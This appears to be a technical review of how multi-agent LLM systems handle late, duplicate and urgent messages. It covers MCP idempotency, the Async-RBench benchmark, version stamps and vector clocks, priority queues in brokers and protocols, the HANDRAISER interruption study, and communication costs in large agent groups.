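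Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to resend a request under a new request identifier if the connection breaks before a reply arrives. Under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server is to treat the broken connection as a cancellation and stop work as soon as practical. Stopping prevents the purchase of a second ticket only if the server has not yet paid for the first.

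In May 2026 the US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. The July changes did not add a general way for a server to recognise a repeated request.

### A benchmark that controls when results arrive

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with results that arrive while they are doing other work. In its opening example, an orchestrator is repairing a code repository. Subagent A reports that the tests pass, and subagent B then delivers a clean-up that changes the code. A's report was true when A sent it but does not cover the new code, and the orchestrator gets no message about this. The orchestrator should adapt its repair to the new code and rerun the affected tests, while keeping the server that subagent C has set up.

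The benchmark has 200 tasks, adapted from five existing benchmarks and divided evenly among eight scenarios. The last column gives the average score out of 100 for the nine agents tested.

| Scenario | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed authority | The correct details of an invoice arrive after the orchestrator has filled in a summary table | 29.1 |
| Stale result | An old offer arrives after the orchestrator has saved a newer agreement for $42 | 40.2 |
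| Conflict | New evidence about a slow database arrives after the orchestrator has ranked the likely causes | 31.2 |
| Duplicate | A subagent's completion message arrives a second time | 8.6 |
| Partial result | Columns from two spreadsheets arrive before the complete merged table | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | A delivery agent declines its part of an order | 12.2 |
| Change of scope | An audio file arrives after the orchestrator has planned to play it on only one slide | 57.5 |
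| Straggler | A key diagnosis is late, and fewer subagents can now run at once | 60.7 |

Results would seldom arrive by chance at the moment a scenario requires, so a controller holds each finished result until certain conditions are met, such as the orchestrator having read another result or written a particular file. The controller adds at most one result to each call to the orchestrator's model and normally allows up to four responses before it delivers the next. If the conditions are still unmet after a maximum time, it releases the result anyway.

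#### Scoring one response

For each target result, the researchers wrote a contract that the agents never see. It lists what the orchestrator must change, what it must preserve, what it must avoid and what it must recheck. It also describes the outcome that must hold at the end of the run. The process score *P* is the average over whichever of the four parts apply, the outcome score *Q* covers the end state, and both run from 0 to 1. The score for the response is

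100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2

In the paper's example, an orchestrator running GPT-5.6 Terra is writing a research proposal about image generation when a late result adds requirements for speed and memory use.

| Part | What the orchestrator did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Added the new requirements | 1 |
| Preserve | Kept the original research goals | 1 |
| Avoid | The contract prohibited nothing | Not counted |
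| Recheck | Never properly checked the revised proposal | 0 |

*P* is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 2/3. The final proposal met all the outcome conditions, so *Q* is 1, and the score is 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 83.3. A proper check would have raised the score to 100. The score would have been 0 if the orchestrator had ended the run before the result arrived.

In this example, the controller reached its time limit and released the result before at least one of the messages that should have come first.

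### Low scores, especially on duplicates

Each agent attempted every task three times. Overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. To check that the contracts were reasonable, Zeng and colleagues ran recovery programs written for each one, which scored 96.4 to 98.8. They also had three of the agents continue without seeing the target result, and these scored 3.7 to 16.1. So the agents used the messages but missed much of what each one required.

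Models that scored well on handling results did not always complete more tasks. Qwen3.7 Plus ranked third on the benchmark's score but seventh on the share of tasks completed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked sixth on the score and third on tasks completed. An agent can respond well to one message and still fail elsewhere in the task.

The very low averages for duplicates and failures are hard to interpret because they include runs that ended before the target result arrived. This scoring may be harsh for duplicates. An orchestrator that has used the first copy and finished its work has no reason to wait for a second, but it gets zero if it stops before the second arrives. Zeng and colleagues do not report how much of the 8.6 average this explains.

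A duplicate report may do little harm. In one recorded case, a subagent's report on a scheduling app arrived twice with the same identifier. The orchestrator had already accepted the report and recorded a second acceptance, but the log does not show that it repeated any work.

A subagent can fail in these tasks by crashing or by returning an unusable result. In one run, a subagent building part of a food-delivery app could not see the real application, so it invented orders and its own rules for grouping them. The orchestrator rejected this work, kept the results of three other subagents and wrote the missing part itself, which is the kind of selective recovery the scenario calls for.

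#### Waiting for everything worked better

Zeng and colleagues also ran the tasks with batched delivery. The subagents still worked at the same time, but the orchestrator received their results together after all of them had stopped. On average, the agents completed 29.7% of tasks with batched delivery and 26.0% with asynchronous delivery. All nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. The smallest drop is only six of an agent's 600 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall result because all nine agents did worse.

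Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens with asynchronous delivery, and most of the increase was in the orchestrator. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the orchestrator's token use doubled while the subagents' hardly changed.

In one scheduling task, an orchestrator gave its final answer while a subagent still held half of the plans. The run ended, the system shut the subagent down, and the plans never arrived. The benchmark did not prevent this, but ordinary software could by refusing to let an orchestrator finish while a required result is outstanding.

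Another task required recovering records from an encrypted database log. Under asynchronous delivery, two orchestrators opened the database before any report had arrived, then filled in records from assumptions. They left one value at 100 when it should have been 150. With batched delivery, the same models decoded the log first. The subagents' reports did not contain the full answer in either case, so the runs differed in whether the orchestrator looked at the evidence before acting. These two pairs of runs were hand-picked and don't prove that the timing caused the mistakes.

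Zeng and colleagues told three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result, but this did not help much. Their scores rose by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5 to 10.2% more model calls. The paper does not report whether the agents followed the instruction. The instruction also seems poorly suited to stale and duplicate messages, where the right response is usually to leave the plan alone.

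#### Difficult timing and unmeasured time

The controller delivers results at moments chosen to make them hard to handle, so the scores do not measure how often such moments occur in ordinary use or how much damage they do there. Each task also has only one target result, whereas several could overlap in a real system. The orchestrator and subagents always ran on the same model.

Zeng and colleagues report tokens and model calls for asynchronous and batched delivery but not how long either took, and saving time is the main reason to work asynchronously. Since the asynchronous system's 26.0 is about 88% of the batched system's 29.7, it would have to finish its runs in less than about 88% of the time to complete more tasks per hour. It might well do that when the orchestrator has plenty of independent work. If the orchestrator has little to do until the results arrive, running the subagents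 in parallel and waiting for all of them gives most of the time saving with less risk.

### Numbers, versions, keys and clocks

Late, repeated and reordered messages were a problem in distributed systems long before language models. Engineers developed several remedies that ordinary programs can apply before a model reads the messages.

| Remedy | What the software adds | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
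| Sequence number | The sender numbers its messages 1, 2, 3 and so on | Whether the latest message is based on current facts |
| Version stamp | A message names the version of the plan or file it is based on | Whether a change since then matters |
| Idempotency key | Every attempt at one operation carries the same key | Whether two operations with different keys amount to the same thing |
| Logical clock | Agents attach counters that show which events could have influenced others | Which of two independent results is right |

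A sequence number lets the receiver put one sender's messages in order, discard copies and notice a gap. It would catch the duplicate report on the scheduling app if the copy kept its original number. Software can therefore handle part of the worst-scoring scenario in Async-RBench, but a model may still have to recognise when a subagent has done the same job twice and sent two differently worded reports.

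#### Retrying a payment

Idempotency keys prevent retries from repeating an action. In slides for a conference of MCP developers, Munjal recommends that the caller create the key before its first attempt and reuse it for every retry. When the server first receives the key, it performs the operation and saves the key with the result in a single transaction. If the key arrives again, the server returns the saved result.

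In MCP, the request identifier can't serve as this key because resending a lost request requires a new identifier. The key has to be one of the values passed to the tool. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) argues that the code between the model and the tool should manage the key, since the model doesn't receive the reason a call failed. That code also has to distinguish a retry from a new operation. If the client changes the travel date and the planner keeps the old key, the server may return the old ticket. If the planner makes a new key for a retry, the client may get two tickets.

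Idempotent operations need no key, so a tool that sets the number of seats to two is safer to retry than one that adds a seat.

#### One stale fare

Suppose the planner's software keeps a record of the trip and raises its version number whenever the client changes something.

| Time | Event | Trip version |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The planner asks a fare agent for flights on 12 March | 1 |
| 10:01 | The client moves the trip to 13 March, and the planner sends a second search | 2 |
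| 10:03 | The second search returns a fare of $290 | 2 |
| 10:05 | The first search, held up by a slow website, returns a fare of $240 | 2 |

The last message might look like this:

```json
{
  "sender": "fare-agent",
  "sequence": 2,
  "trip_version": 1,
  "content": "Cheapest fare to SPI: $240, landing at 11:20."
}
```

The text doesn't give the date. A planner that acts on the newest message would choose the $240 fare and put the client on a flight a day early. The sequence number would not help, because this is the second message the fare agent sent. But a program can compare the message's base version, 1, with the trip's current version, 2, and mark the message as stale before the planner's model reads it.

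The booking agent needs the same check before it pays. Its request should carry version 2, and its software should go ahead only if the trip is still at that version. If the check and the payment are separate steps, the client could change the date between them. If one system controls both the trip record and the payment, it can combine the check and the payment in a single transaction. Otherwise, the planner needs a way to cancel.

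The model must still judge what the change affects. If the client had changed only the hotel, the version would also have risen, but the $240 fare would still be valid. Separate versions for the flight and the hotel would avoid that false alarm, though someone has to work out in advance what depends on what. The stale message may also contain useful information. A client who learns that flying a day earlier saves $50 might switch back to the earlier date.

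#### When no agent's result came first

Clocks on different machines can disagree, so timestamps don't reliably show which event influenced which. In 1978, Leslie Lamport proposed a logical clock that uses counters instead. Each agent adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to its messages. When an agent receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's, so an agent at 4 that gets a message stamped 7 goes to 8. An event that could have influenced another always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove influence.

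A vector clock fills this gap by keeping a separate counter for each agent. In the repository example, suppose A tests the code and B cleans it up, and neither has heard from the other. With A's counter first, A's report carries [1, 0] and B's carries [0, 1]. Each report is ahead on one counter, so neither agent's work took account of the other's. A program can warn the orchestrator that the tests did not cover the clean-up, even though no message mentions this.

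For code, naming the tested revision serves much the same purpose and is simpler. In another Async-RBench task, a report on a security repair listed the identifiers of the tested revisions, but another subagent had since rewritten the repository's history. A program could compare those identifiers with the current ones and require a new test if they differ.

A program cannot settle a disagreement about substance by counting results. When subagents searched a repository for a leaked secret, two scans found nothing and a third found it. All three were right, because the third had searched deleted data that the others did not cover. To reconcile them, the orchestrator had to read what each scan had examined. In a task about saving charts to a file, a late report stated that all 182 existing tests passed but that none covered the kind of chart at issue, which a count of passed tests would not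 have shown.

### Thinking while messages arrive

These remedies help an agent interpret a message it has read. But most agents can take in new messages only between steps, so an agent in the middle of a long chain of reasoning won't see a correction until it stops. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) describes AsyncLLM, a system that lets a model receive input while it thinks.

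AsyncLLM runs several streams of the same model at once. One stream might reason about a problem while another writes updates for the user and a third monitors for new events. The streams share the model's internal memory of the text, so the stream writing updates can read the reasoning as it is generated. Developers choose which parts of the memory each stream can read. The models need no special training.

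Yakushev and colleagues first gave Qwen models incomplete mathematics problems and supplied the missing detail after the models had started reasoning. The models could use the late information, but their answers tended to be less accurate the later it arrived. They did even worse when the correction was a changed image, partly because they had sometimes already answered when it arrived.

In a second test, which is closer to the work of a busy agent, the model watched live logs from a computer system and had to identify faults such as memory leaks. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 34 tasks. A forward pass is one run of the model, which produces one token for each active stream.

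| Method | Correct | Share of events before answering | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all the logs, then answer | 61.8% | 100% | 8,452 |
| Read in turn, answer early if possible | 47.1% | 58.7% | 6,641 |
| AsyncLLM | 55.9% | 55.5% | 3,837 |

AsyncLLM answered after little more than half of the events and got only two fewer tasks right than the method that read every event. With so few tasks, a difference of this size may be due to chance. AsyncLLM's advantage is that it answers sooner, but it probably produced nearly as many tokens as the slowest method because it had about two streams active on average.

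The model's accuracy was below 10% until the researchers told it to consider only problems with resource use and to keep its reasoning short. Before that, it spent so long on irrelevant details that it fell behind the logs. Yakushev and colleagues also warn that a fast stream may take a harmful action before a slower one can stop it.

Like other methods that share a model's internal state, AsyncLLM is hard to use between companies. It also doesn't check whether a message is still true. If the $240 fare reached the planner while it was reasoning, the planner would still need the version stamp to tell that the fare was for the wrong day.

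## Priority and interruption: which message is handled first

A version stamp can show that a fare is out of date, but it doesn't get a correction to the agent any sooner. Suppose a booking agent has seven questions about fares waiting, followed by a request to buy a ticket. Then the client cancels the trip. If the agent handles messages in the order they arrived, it buys the ticket before it reads the cancellation.

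An agent can take seconds or minutes to handle one message, because it may need several model calls and a slow tool. An ordinary web server usually handles a request in milliseconds, so the order of its queue rarely matters. An agent's developer has to decide which messages may jump the queue and whether any may stop work already begun.

### No standard field for urgency

A2A version 1.0 has no priority field in messages, tasks or the settings sent with a message, according to Google Cloud's field reference. It also has no deadline field, although FIPA-ACL had one, `reply-by`, more than twenty years ago.

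A sender can still put a priority in `metadata`, which accepts any names and values. Solace Agent Mesh's *A2A Protocol* gives an example of a request to analyse sales data:

```json
"metadata": {
  "agent_name": "analysis_agent",
  "priority": "high"
}
```

A priority field in `metadata` works among agents whose developers know the convention, but another company's agent can ignore the field and still comply with A2A. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets developers define the contents of `metadata` in an extension, so a group of companies could agree on a priority extension. Some smaller projects build such fields into their formats. *Task Reference*, for example, describes a task format with an urgency level and a deadline.

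In A2A, a client cancels a task with a separate method, `CancelTask`, so the remote agent's software can recognise the request without using a model and act on it ahead of any waiting `SendMessage` calls. A correction such as "13 March, not 12" arrives as an ordinary message, so the software can't tell from the method that it is urgent.

Requests in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have no priority field. The protocol's schema does include a number called `priority`, but it is a note about how the client might use or display a piece of content. It doesn't affect which request the server handles first.

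In NLIP, neither the required fields nor the optional `control` label indicates urgency. A sender can write "urgent" in the text, but a model has to read the message to see it, so the word can't help the model choose which message to read first.

### How brokers route and rank messages

Developers can put a message broker between the agents. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) describes how brokers such as RabbitMQ route messages. The sender attaches a routing key, such as `booking.cancel`, to each message and sends it to an exchange, the part of the broker that sorts incoming messages. The exchange puts the message in the queues whose rules match the key, and the receiving agent's software takes messages from its queue.

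According to RabbitMQ's *Priority Support in Queues*, the sender gives each message a priority number, and the broker delivers higher-numbered messages first. Quorum queues, which keep copies of each message on several machines, have 32 levels, from 0 to 31. The older classic queues can have up to 255, though the guide recommends between two and four.

A quorum queue always delivers the highest-priority messages first, so a steady stream of urgent messages can hold up routine ones forever, a problem called starvation. A classic queue works down through the priority levels in cycles and holds new urgent messages until the next cycle, so routine messages always get a turn.

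Unmarked messages count as priority 4 in a quorum queue and 0 in a classic one. Marking a message 2 therefore puts it ahead of unmarked messages in a classic queue but behind them in a quorum queue. How priorities work also depends on the software version. In *RMQ 4.2.4 OR 4.3*, Cheruvu (2026) asked on the broker's mailing list how to restore message priorities after moving from classic to quorum queues. Someone replied that quorum queues had worked quite differently until version 4.3, released that April.

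#### Messages that have already left the queue

A broker can rank only the messages it still holds. To save time, receivers often let it send several in advance, which is called prefetching. In RabbitMQ's example, a receiver accepts up to ten messages at a time and already has ten routine ones when a top-priority message reaches the broker. The urgent message has to wait while the receiver processes routine ones.

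If an agent fetches ten messages at once and spends ten seconds on each, an urgent message that arrives just after the fetch waits about 100 seconds. The delay would hardly matter for a program that handles each message in a millisecond. Fetching one message at a time avoids most of the delay and adds little overhead, since fetching takes far less time than a model call.

An urgent message can also lose its priority if the agent's software can't process it and returns it to a quorum queue. The broker then places it with the other returned messages, in the order they came back.

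RabbitMQ's documentation advises developers to consider separate queues before they use priorities. A booking agent could have one queue for cancellations and corrections and another for everything else. Its software would check the urgent queue first, but could take one routine message after every few urgent ones so that routine messages still get handled. While the model is busy, a small program could also watch the urgent queue and block payments.

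#### SLIM

*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini et al., November 2026) describes a messaging layer for agents. SLIM can carry both A2A and MCP. The document is a draft, and its four authors all work for Cisco.

SLIM routes messages by name, and each routing node keeps a table of which connections lead to which names. A message to `acme/travel/booking` can go to any running copy of the company's booking agent, while a fourth component in the name specifies one copy. A new request for fares can go to any copy, but a cancellation normally has to reach the copy doing the job.

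The SLIM draft lists header fields for the names of both sides, identifiers and a time-to-live, but none for priority. Developers can choose whether the software acknowledges and resends messages, but this affects whether messages arrive, not which one the agent handles first. When SLIM's optional end-to-end encryption is on, routing nodes can read only the routing information, so even a node with a language model can't judge urgency from the text. The sender would have to put an urgency label outside the encrypted part, where every routing node could read it.

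### What priority does to waiting times

Suppose a booking agent receives an average of one urgent and seven routine messages every 100 seconds, arriving at random. Each message takes 10 seconds to handle on average, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The agent therefore has 80 seconds of work in every 100 on average, which keeps it busy 80% of the time.

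A new message first has to wait for the one in progress. With exponentially distributed handling times, the average remaining time is 10 seconds, however long the agent has already spent on the message. The agent is busy for 80% of arrivals, so the average delay from this cause, *R*, is 8 seconds.

The new message also waits for those ahead of it. If the average wait is *W* seconds, an average of 0.08*W* messages are waiting at any moment, and each takes 10 seconds. In order of arrival, this gives

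*W* = 8 + 0.8*W*, so *W* = 40 seconds

If urgent messages go first, an urgent one waits only for the message in progress and for other urgent ones. Routine messages wait for everything already in the queue, and for any urgent messages that arrive in the meantime. Let *u* be the share of time the agent spends on urgent messages, here 0.1, and *b* the share of time it is busy, here 0.8. The average waits are

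urgent: *R* / (1 − *u*) = 8 / 0.9 ≈ 8.9 seconds

routine: *R* / ((1 − *u*)(1 − *b*)) = 8 / (0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 44.4 seconds

Urgent messages wait 31 seconds less, and routine ones only 4.4 seconds more. But there are seven routine messages for every urgent one, so the average over all messages is still (8.9 + 7 × 44.4) / 8 = 40 seconds. The agent works at the same speed in either order, and every second that one message gains, others lose. (The average would change if one kind of message took longer than the other. Putting short messages first lowers it.)

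The benefit also depends on how few messages are urgent. The table varies how many messages senders mark as urgent and keeps the total the same.

| Messages marked urgent | Wait if marked urgent | Wait if marked routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 8.9 s | 44.4 s |
| 1 in 4 | 10.0 s | 50.0 s |
| 1 in 2 | 13.3 s | 66.7 s |
| 3 in 4 | 20.0 s | 100.0 s |
| All | 40.0 s | – |

When every sender marks its messages urgent, the agent is back to handling them in order of arrival. Yet each sender gains by marking its own messages urgent. At the top of the table, a sender that marks a routine message as urgent cuts its own wait by 35 seconds, and the delay it causes is spread over everyone else. As more senders do this, those that still label messages accurately wait longer and have more reason to do the same.

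Shortening the wait for everyone requires less work per message or more agents. If each message took 8 seconds instead of 10, the average wait would fall from 40 seconds to 14. Adding a second booking agent to the same queue instead would cut the wait to about 2 seconds, without increasing the tokens used per message. SLIM's shared names make it fairly easy to add a second agent for new requests. A second agent helps less with messages about a task that another agent has already started, unless the two share their records.

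### Who decides what is urgent

The sender usually knows most about the consequences of delay. For example, a trip planner knows that its client has cancelled before the booking agent does. But the planner can't see what else the booking agent has to do, and it benefits from overstating the urgency of its own messages. It can do this without being dishonest, since an agent whose instructions stress the importance of its task may well describe all its messages as important.

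The receiver can judge whether a message affects its next step, and it has no reason to favour one sender's messages. But it must look at each message before ranking it, which takes time. If the booking agent's own model took one extra second to rank each message, the agent would be busy 88% of the time and the average wait would rise to more than 70 seconds. Ordinary code or a separate small model could rank the messages without slowing the agent down.

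A router or broker handles the traffic from every sender, so it can limit how many urgent messages each one may send. It can also use the sender's identity and the message type to set priority. But it has no information about what the receiver is about to do, and it can't read the content of encrypted messages.

A sensible division would be for the sender to supply facts and for the receiver's software to rank the messages by fixed rules. Instead of `"priority": "high"`, the planner could send

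```json
{
  "type": "cancel",
  "task": "task-7",
  "needed_by": "10:15",
  "if_late": "The client pays $280 for a ticket they can't use."
}
```

The booking agent's software can process any message that cancels or changes a task before it processes that task's payment. It can check the task's number against its own records, and someone can later compare the deadlines a sender claimed with what happened. A model or a person can read the last field if the rules don't determine which message to handle first.

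#### Judging urgency from the text

A model can easily tell that "Stop, the client has cancelled" is more urgent than a question about luggage. In harder cases, urgency depends on facts outside the message. "The client now prefers 13 March" doesn't sound urgent, but it is if the agent is about to pay for 12 March. "URGENT: please confirm receipt" may need no action at all. A model would need to see the agent's current plan as well as the message to rank these correctly.

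Some indirect evidence suggests caution about letting models rank waiting messages. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the seriousness of a mistake had little effect on whether models stopped or asked. In the interruption experiments described below, models overestimated how much they had understood. Neither study asked models to rank messages. A direct test could give a model the agent's plan and a set of messages with known deadlines, then compare how many deadlines the agent misses using the model's order and using simple rules.

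When a model ranks messages by their text, senders can learn which wording moves their messages up the queue. Rules based on message types and deadlines are easier to audit.

### Interrupting work in progress

In the example with two classes, an urgent message still waits an average of 8.9 seconds, almost all of it for the message in progress. If urgent messages could interrupt that message, and the agent could later resume where it had stopped, their average wait would fall to 1.1 seconds. Routine messages would finish only about a second later.

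Agents can pause fairly easily between steps, since their work so far stays in the context window. Interrupting an agent during a step is riskier. If it has sent a payment and is waiting for the confirmation, stopping there leaves it unsure whether it has bought the ticket. If it has to restart the interrupted work, routine messages will take longer than the calculation suggests.

#### HANDRAISER: a listener that has heard enough

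*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (April 2026) describes HANDRAISER, a system trained to choose when a listening agent should stop another agent's message partway. The listener interrupts because it already knows enough to respond or because it is confused.

The speaker sends its message in chunks, normally of 16 tokens. After each chunk, the listener's model writes a single token, "Yes" to interrupt or "No" to let the speaker continue. After a "Yes", the speaker must stop and let the listener reply.

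An early interruption saves tokens in the current message, but it can cost more later. If the speaker had 40 tokens left to write, and the listener then needs an extra exchange of 100 tokens to find out what it missed, the interruption costs 60 tokens. HANDRAISER therefore has to estimate how the rest of the conversation would go:

change in cost = later tokens with the interruption − later tokens without it − tokens the speaker no longer writes

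To get these figures for training, the researchers treated the end of each chunk as a possible branch in the conversation. They let the listener reply to the partial message, then continued the conversation to its end with interruptions at random points. They repeated this several times and averaged the results to estimate each branch's cost and chance of success. Branches where interrupting lowered the cost without lowering the chance of success became examples of when to say "Yes", and the rest became examples of "No". The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on these examples.

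#### How long a chunk should be

Each check costs one token. A message of *L* tokens in chunks of *c* tokens needs about *L*/*c* checks, and an interruption saves at least one chunk. In the worst case, it saves only the last one, so it pays for the checks when

*c* > *L*/*c*, or *c* > √*L*

(The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its text gives the right rule.) For a message of 256 tokens, the square root is 16:

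| Chunk size | Checks | Tokens saved if only the last chunk goes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 24 lost |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | Even |
| 32 | 8 | 32 | 24 saved |

The rule covers only the checks, so it doesn't guarantee a saving if the interruption leads to more messages or the listener never interrupts. It also counts only the tokens that models write, not those they read, on the grounds that the listener can keep earlier chunks in memory. A developer who has to make a separate paid call for every chunk may pay much more for the checks.

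In the experiments, small chunks also made the listener decide more often whether to interrupt. A few extra words made little difference to its decision, so the additional checks mostly gave it more chances to interrupt too soon.

#### Three tasks

The researchers tested HANDRAISER on three tasks, with one agent in each allowed to interrupt:

- **Text Pictionary.** One agent describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The guesser can interrupt.
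- **Meeting scheduling.** A traveller has to arrange meetings with two people, whose agents each hold private details about places and free times. The traveller can interrupt.
- **Debate.** One agent argues for the right answer to a difficult question and another for a wrong one. A moderator picks a side and can interrupt both.

The table shows the success rate and the average number of tokens written when the listener was the smaller Llama model. The results are averages over three speakers: Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

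| Method | Pictionary | Meetings | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 0.743; 346 | 0.273; 1,361 | 0.520; 1,531 |
| No interruption, speakers told to be concise | 0.753; 277 | 0.257; 1,155 | 0.523; 829 |
| Interruption at random | 0.710; 360 | 0.197; 1,760 | 0.537; 1,531 |
| Listener prompted to interrupt | 0.500; 461 | 0.200; 1,778 | 0.537; 1,690 |
| HANDRAISER | 0.743; 262 | 0.307; 1,042 | 0.583; 782 |

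HANDRAISER used 24.3%, 23.4% and 48.9% fewer tokens, an average of 32.2%, and did at least as well on every task. The gains in success on meetings and debate are small compared with the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance.

However, most of the saving is possible without interruption. Telling the speakers to be concise saved about 27% on average. Compared with concise speakers, HANDRAISER saved only another 5 to 10%. With the larger Llama model as the listener, it saved between 1.5 and 10%. Developers should probably try asking for concise messages first, since this takes one line in a prompt and no training.

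#### Listeners that interrupt too early

Models that had only a prompt telling them when to interrupt did badly. In Pictionary, success fell from 0.743 to 0.500 while token use rose from 346 to 461. In the meeting task, prompted listeners interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had nearly four chunks. They missed the details in the rest and had to ask for them, so the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15.0.

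The cause seems to be overconfidence. The researchers asked GPT-4o, as the guesser, to rate its understanding after each chunk. Even when its guess was wrong, it usually rated its understanding as good or full. Overconfidence may also help explain why agents ask too few clarifying questions.

Training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. HANDRAISER sometimes interrupted just after a speaker said that the last guess was wrong, and so missed the hint that followed. In the meeting task, a chunk might end with the time a person became free, and the listener would interrupt before it received the time that person had to leave. Sometimes it interrupted only to tell the speaker that the statement seemed incomplete. Letting the listener interrupt only at the end of a sentence or a complete field might prevent some of these mistakes.

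#### More than one interrupter

When all three agents in the meeting task could interrupt one another, tokens per round fell from 103 to 64, but the number of rounds rose from about 13 to 20, which offset most of the saving. The researchers had not retrained the system for this arrangement.

Broadcasts pose a further problem because, under the proposed rule, a speaker that addresses several agents stops at the first interruption. The agent that needs the least information then decides how much the others hear. When each agent needs a different part of the message, it would be better for an agent that has heard enough to stop listening and let the speaker continue.

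One trained listener worked with GPT-4o as the speaker, even though its training had not included GPT-4o. Listeners trained on one task also saved tokens on the other two, though fewer than listeners trained on those tasks.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the smaller listener was weak even for its time. Newer models may be better at judging what they have understood. Many also generate most of their text in private reasoning before they begin a message, so interrupting the message may save a smaller share of the total text.

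## Large groups: the cost of communication and the failure to agree

When an agent broadcasts a message, it writes the text once, but every other agent has to read it. If each of *n* agents broadcasts a 200-token message in a round, the group writes 200*n* tokens and reads 200*n*(*n* − 1). Ten agents together read 18,000 tokens a round, and a hundred read 1.98 million.

Sending everything through a hub uses far fewer tokens. Suppose one of the hundred agents collects a 200-token message from each of the other 99 and sends each of them a 200-token summary. The hub reads 19,800 tokens, and the other agents read 19,800 in total.

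| Agents | Tokens read if everyone broadcasts | Tokens read with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 1,980,000 | 39,600 |
| 1,000 | 199,800,000 | 399,600 |

Broadcasting also fills every agent's context window. In a group of a hundred, each agent reads 19,800 tokens a round, so a window of 128,000 tokens overflows in the seventh round. With a hub, only the hub's window fills that quickly. If the group is divided into ten teams of ten, with one team leader also heading the whole group, the total is still 39,600 tokens a round, but the busiest agent reads only 3,600.

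Summaries save tokens by leaving information out. A 200-token summary of 99 messages has room for about two tokens from each. It can include a total or the lowest fare, but not the evidence behind them. In a group with team leaders, some information is summarized twice.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) shows how this can hide a mistake. Four agents had to count how often "delta" appeared across lists that they held separately. In one team, the agents repeated their counts without sharing the lists. One count was wrong, and all four agents settled on 18. In a team trained to share information, an agent also gave a wrong count, zero, but it sent its list as well, "delta, delta, beta, epsilon". A teammate noticed the two deltas, and the team reached the right total, 5. A hub that passed on only the counts would have removed the list that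 the teammate used to correct the error.

### One budget, more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of group whose members have to share a fixed budget. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The latest version reports results for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

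| Arrangement | Who writes to whom | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | Each agent only to an aggregator, which joins the answers | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator and its subagents | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | As centralised, plus some messages between subagents | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

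A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The percentages measure extra turns, although one passage describes them as extra tokens. Every arrangement had about the same number of tokens for reasoning, 4,800 per trial on average, so those with more turns had fewer tokens for each. A single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, and a hybrid group had about 110.

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* for a group of *n* agents:

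*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

With an exponent of 1.724, doubling a large group multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn on the same budget. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget creates a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents.

The evidence for a ceiling at that size is weak. The curve is based on averages for groups of one to four agents, so its predictions for larger groups are extrapolations. The number of turns also depends heavily on how the agents are arranged. Groups of three took 11.4 turns when independent and 26.1 when decentralised. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The token budget was also very small compared with that of Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents, which proved Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote about six million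 tokens per agent.

#### Which effects hold up

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success rates from 19 factors. The number of agents (*p* = 0.487), the extra turns (*p* = 0.611) and the number of messages per turn (*p* = 0.585) had no clear effect of their own, though all three should matter if communication is the main problem. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

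The paper's best-supported finding, by its own account, is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The statistics support this less firmly than the paper suggests. The coefficient that passes its strictest checks shows only that groups tend to do well on tasks that a single agent also does well. The coefficient that tests the claim itself, for the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, was significant at first (*p* = 0.004) but not after a correction for testing many factors. Still, the 45% rule correctly predicted the outcome for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

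The type of task mattered much more than these coefficients suggest. On financial analysis, average success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with an orchestrator and subagents. One subagent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Decentralised groups also did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7% against 31.8%) and office work (66.4% against 62.9%).

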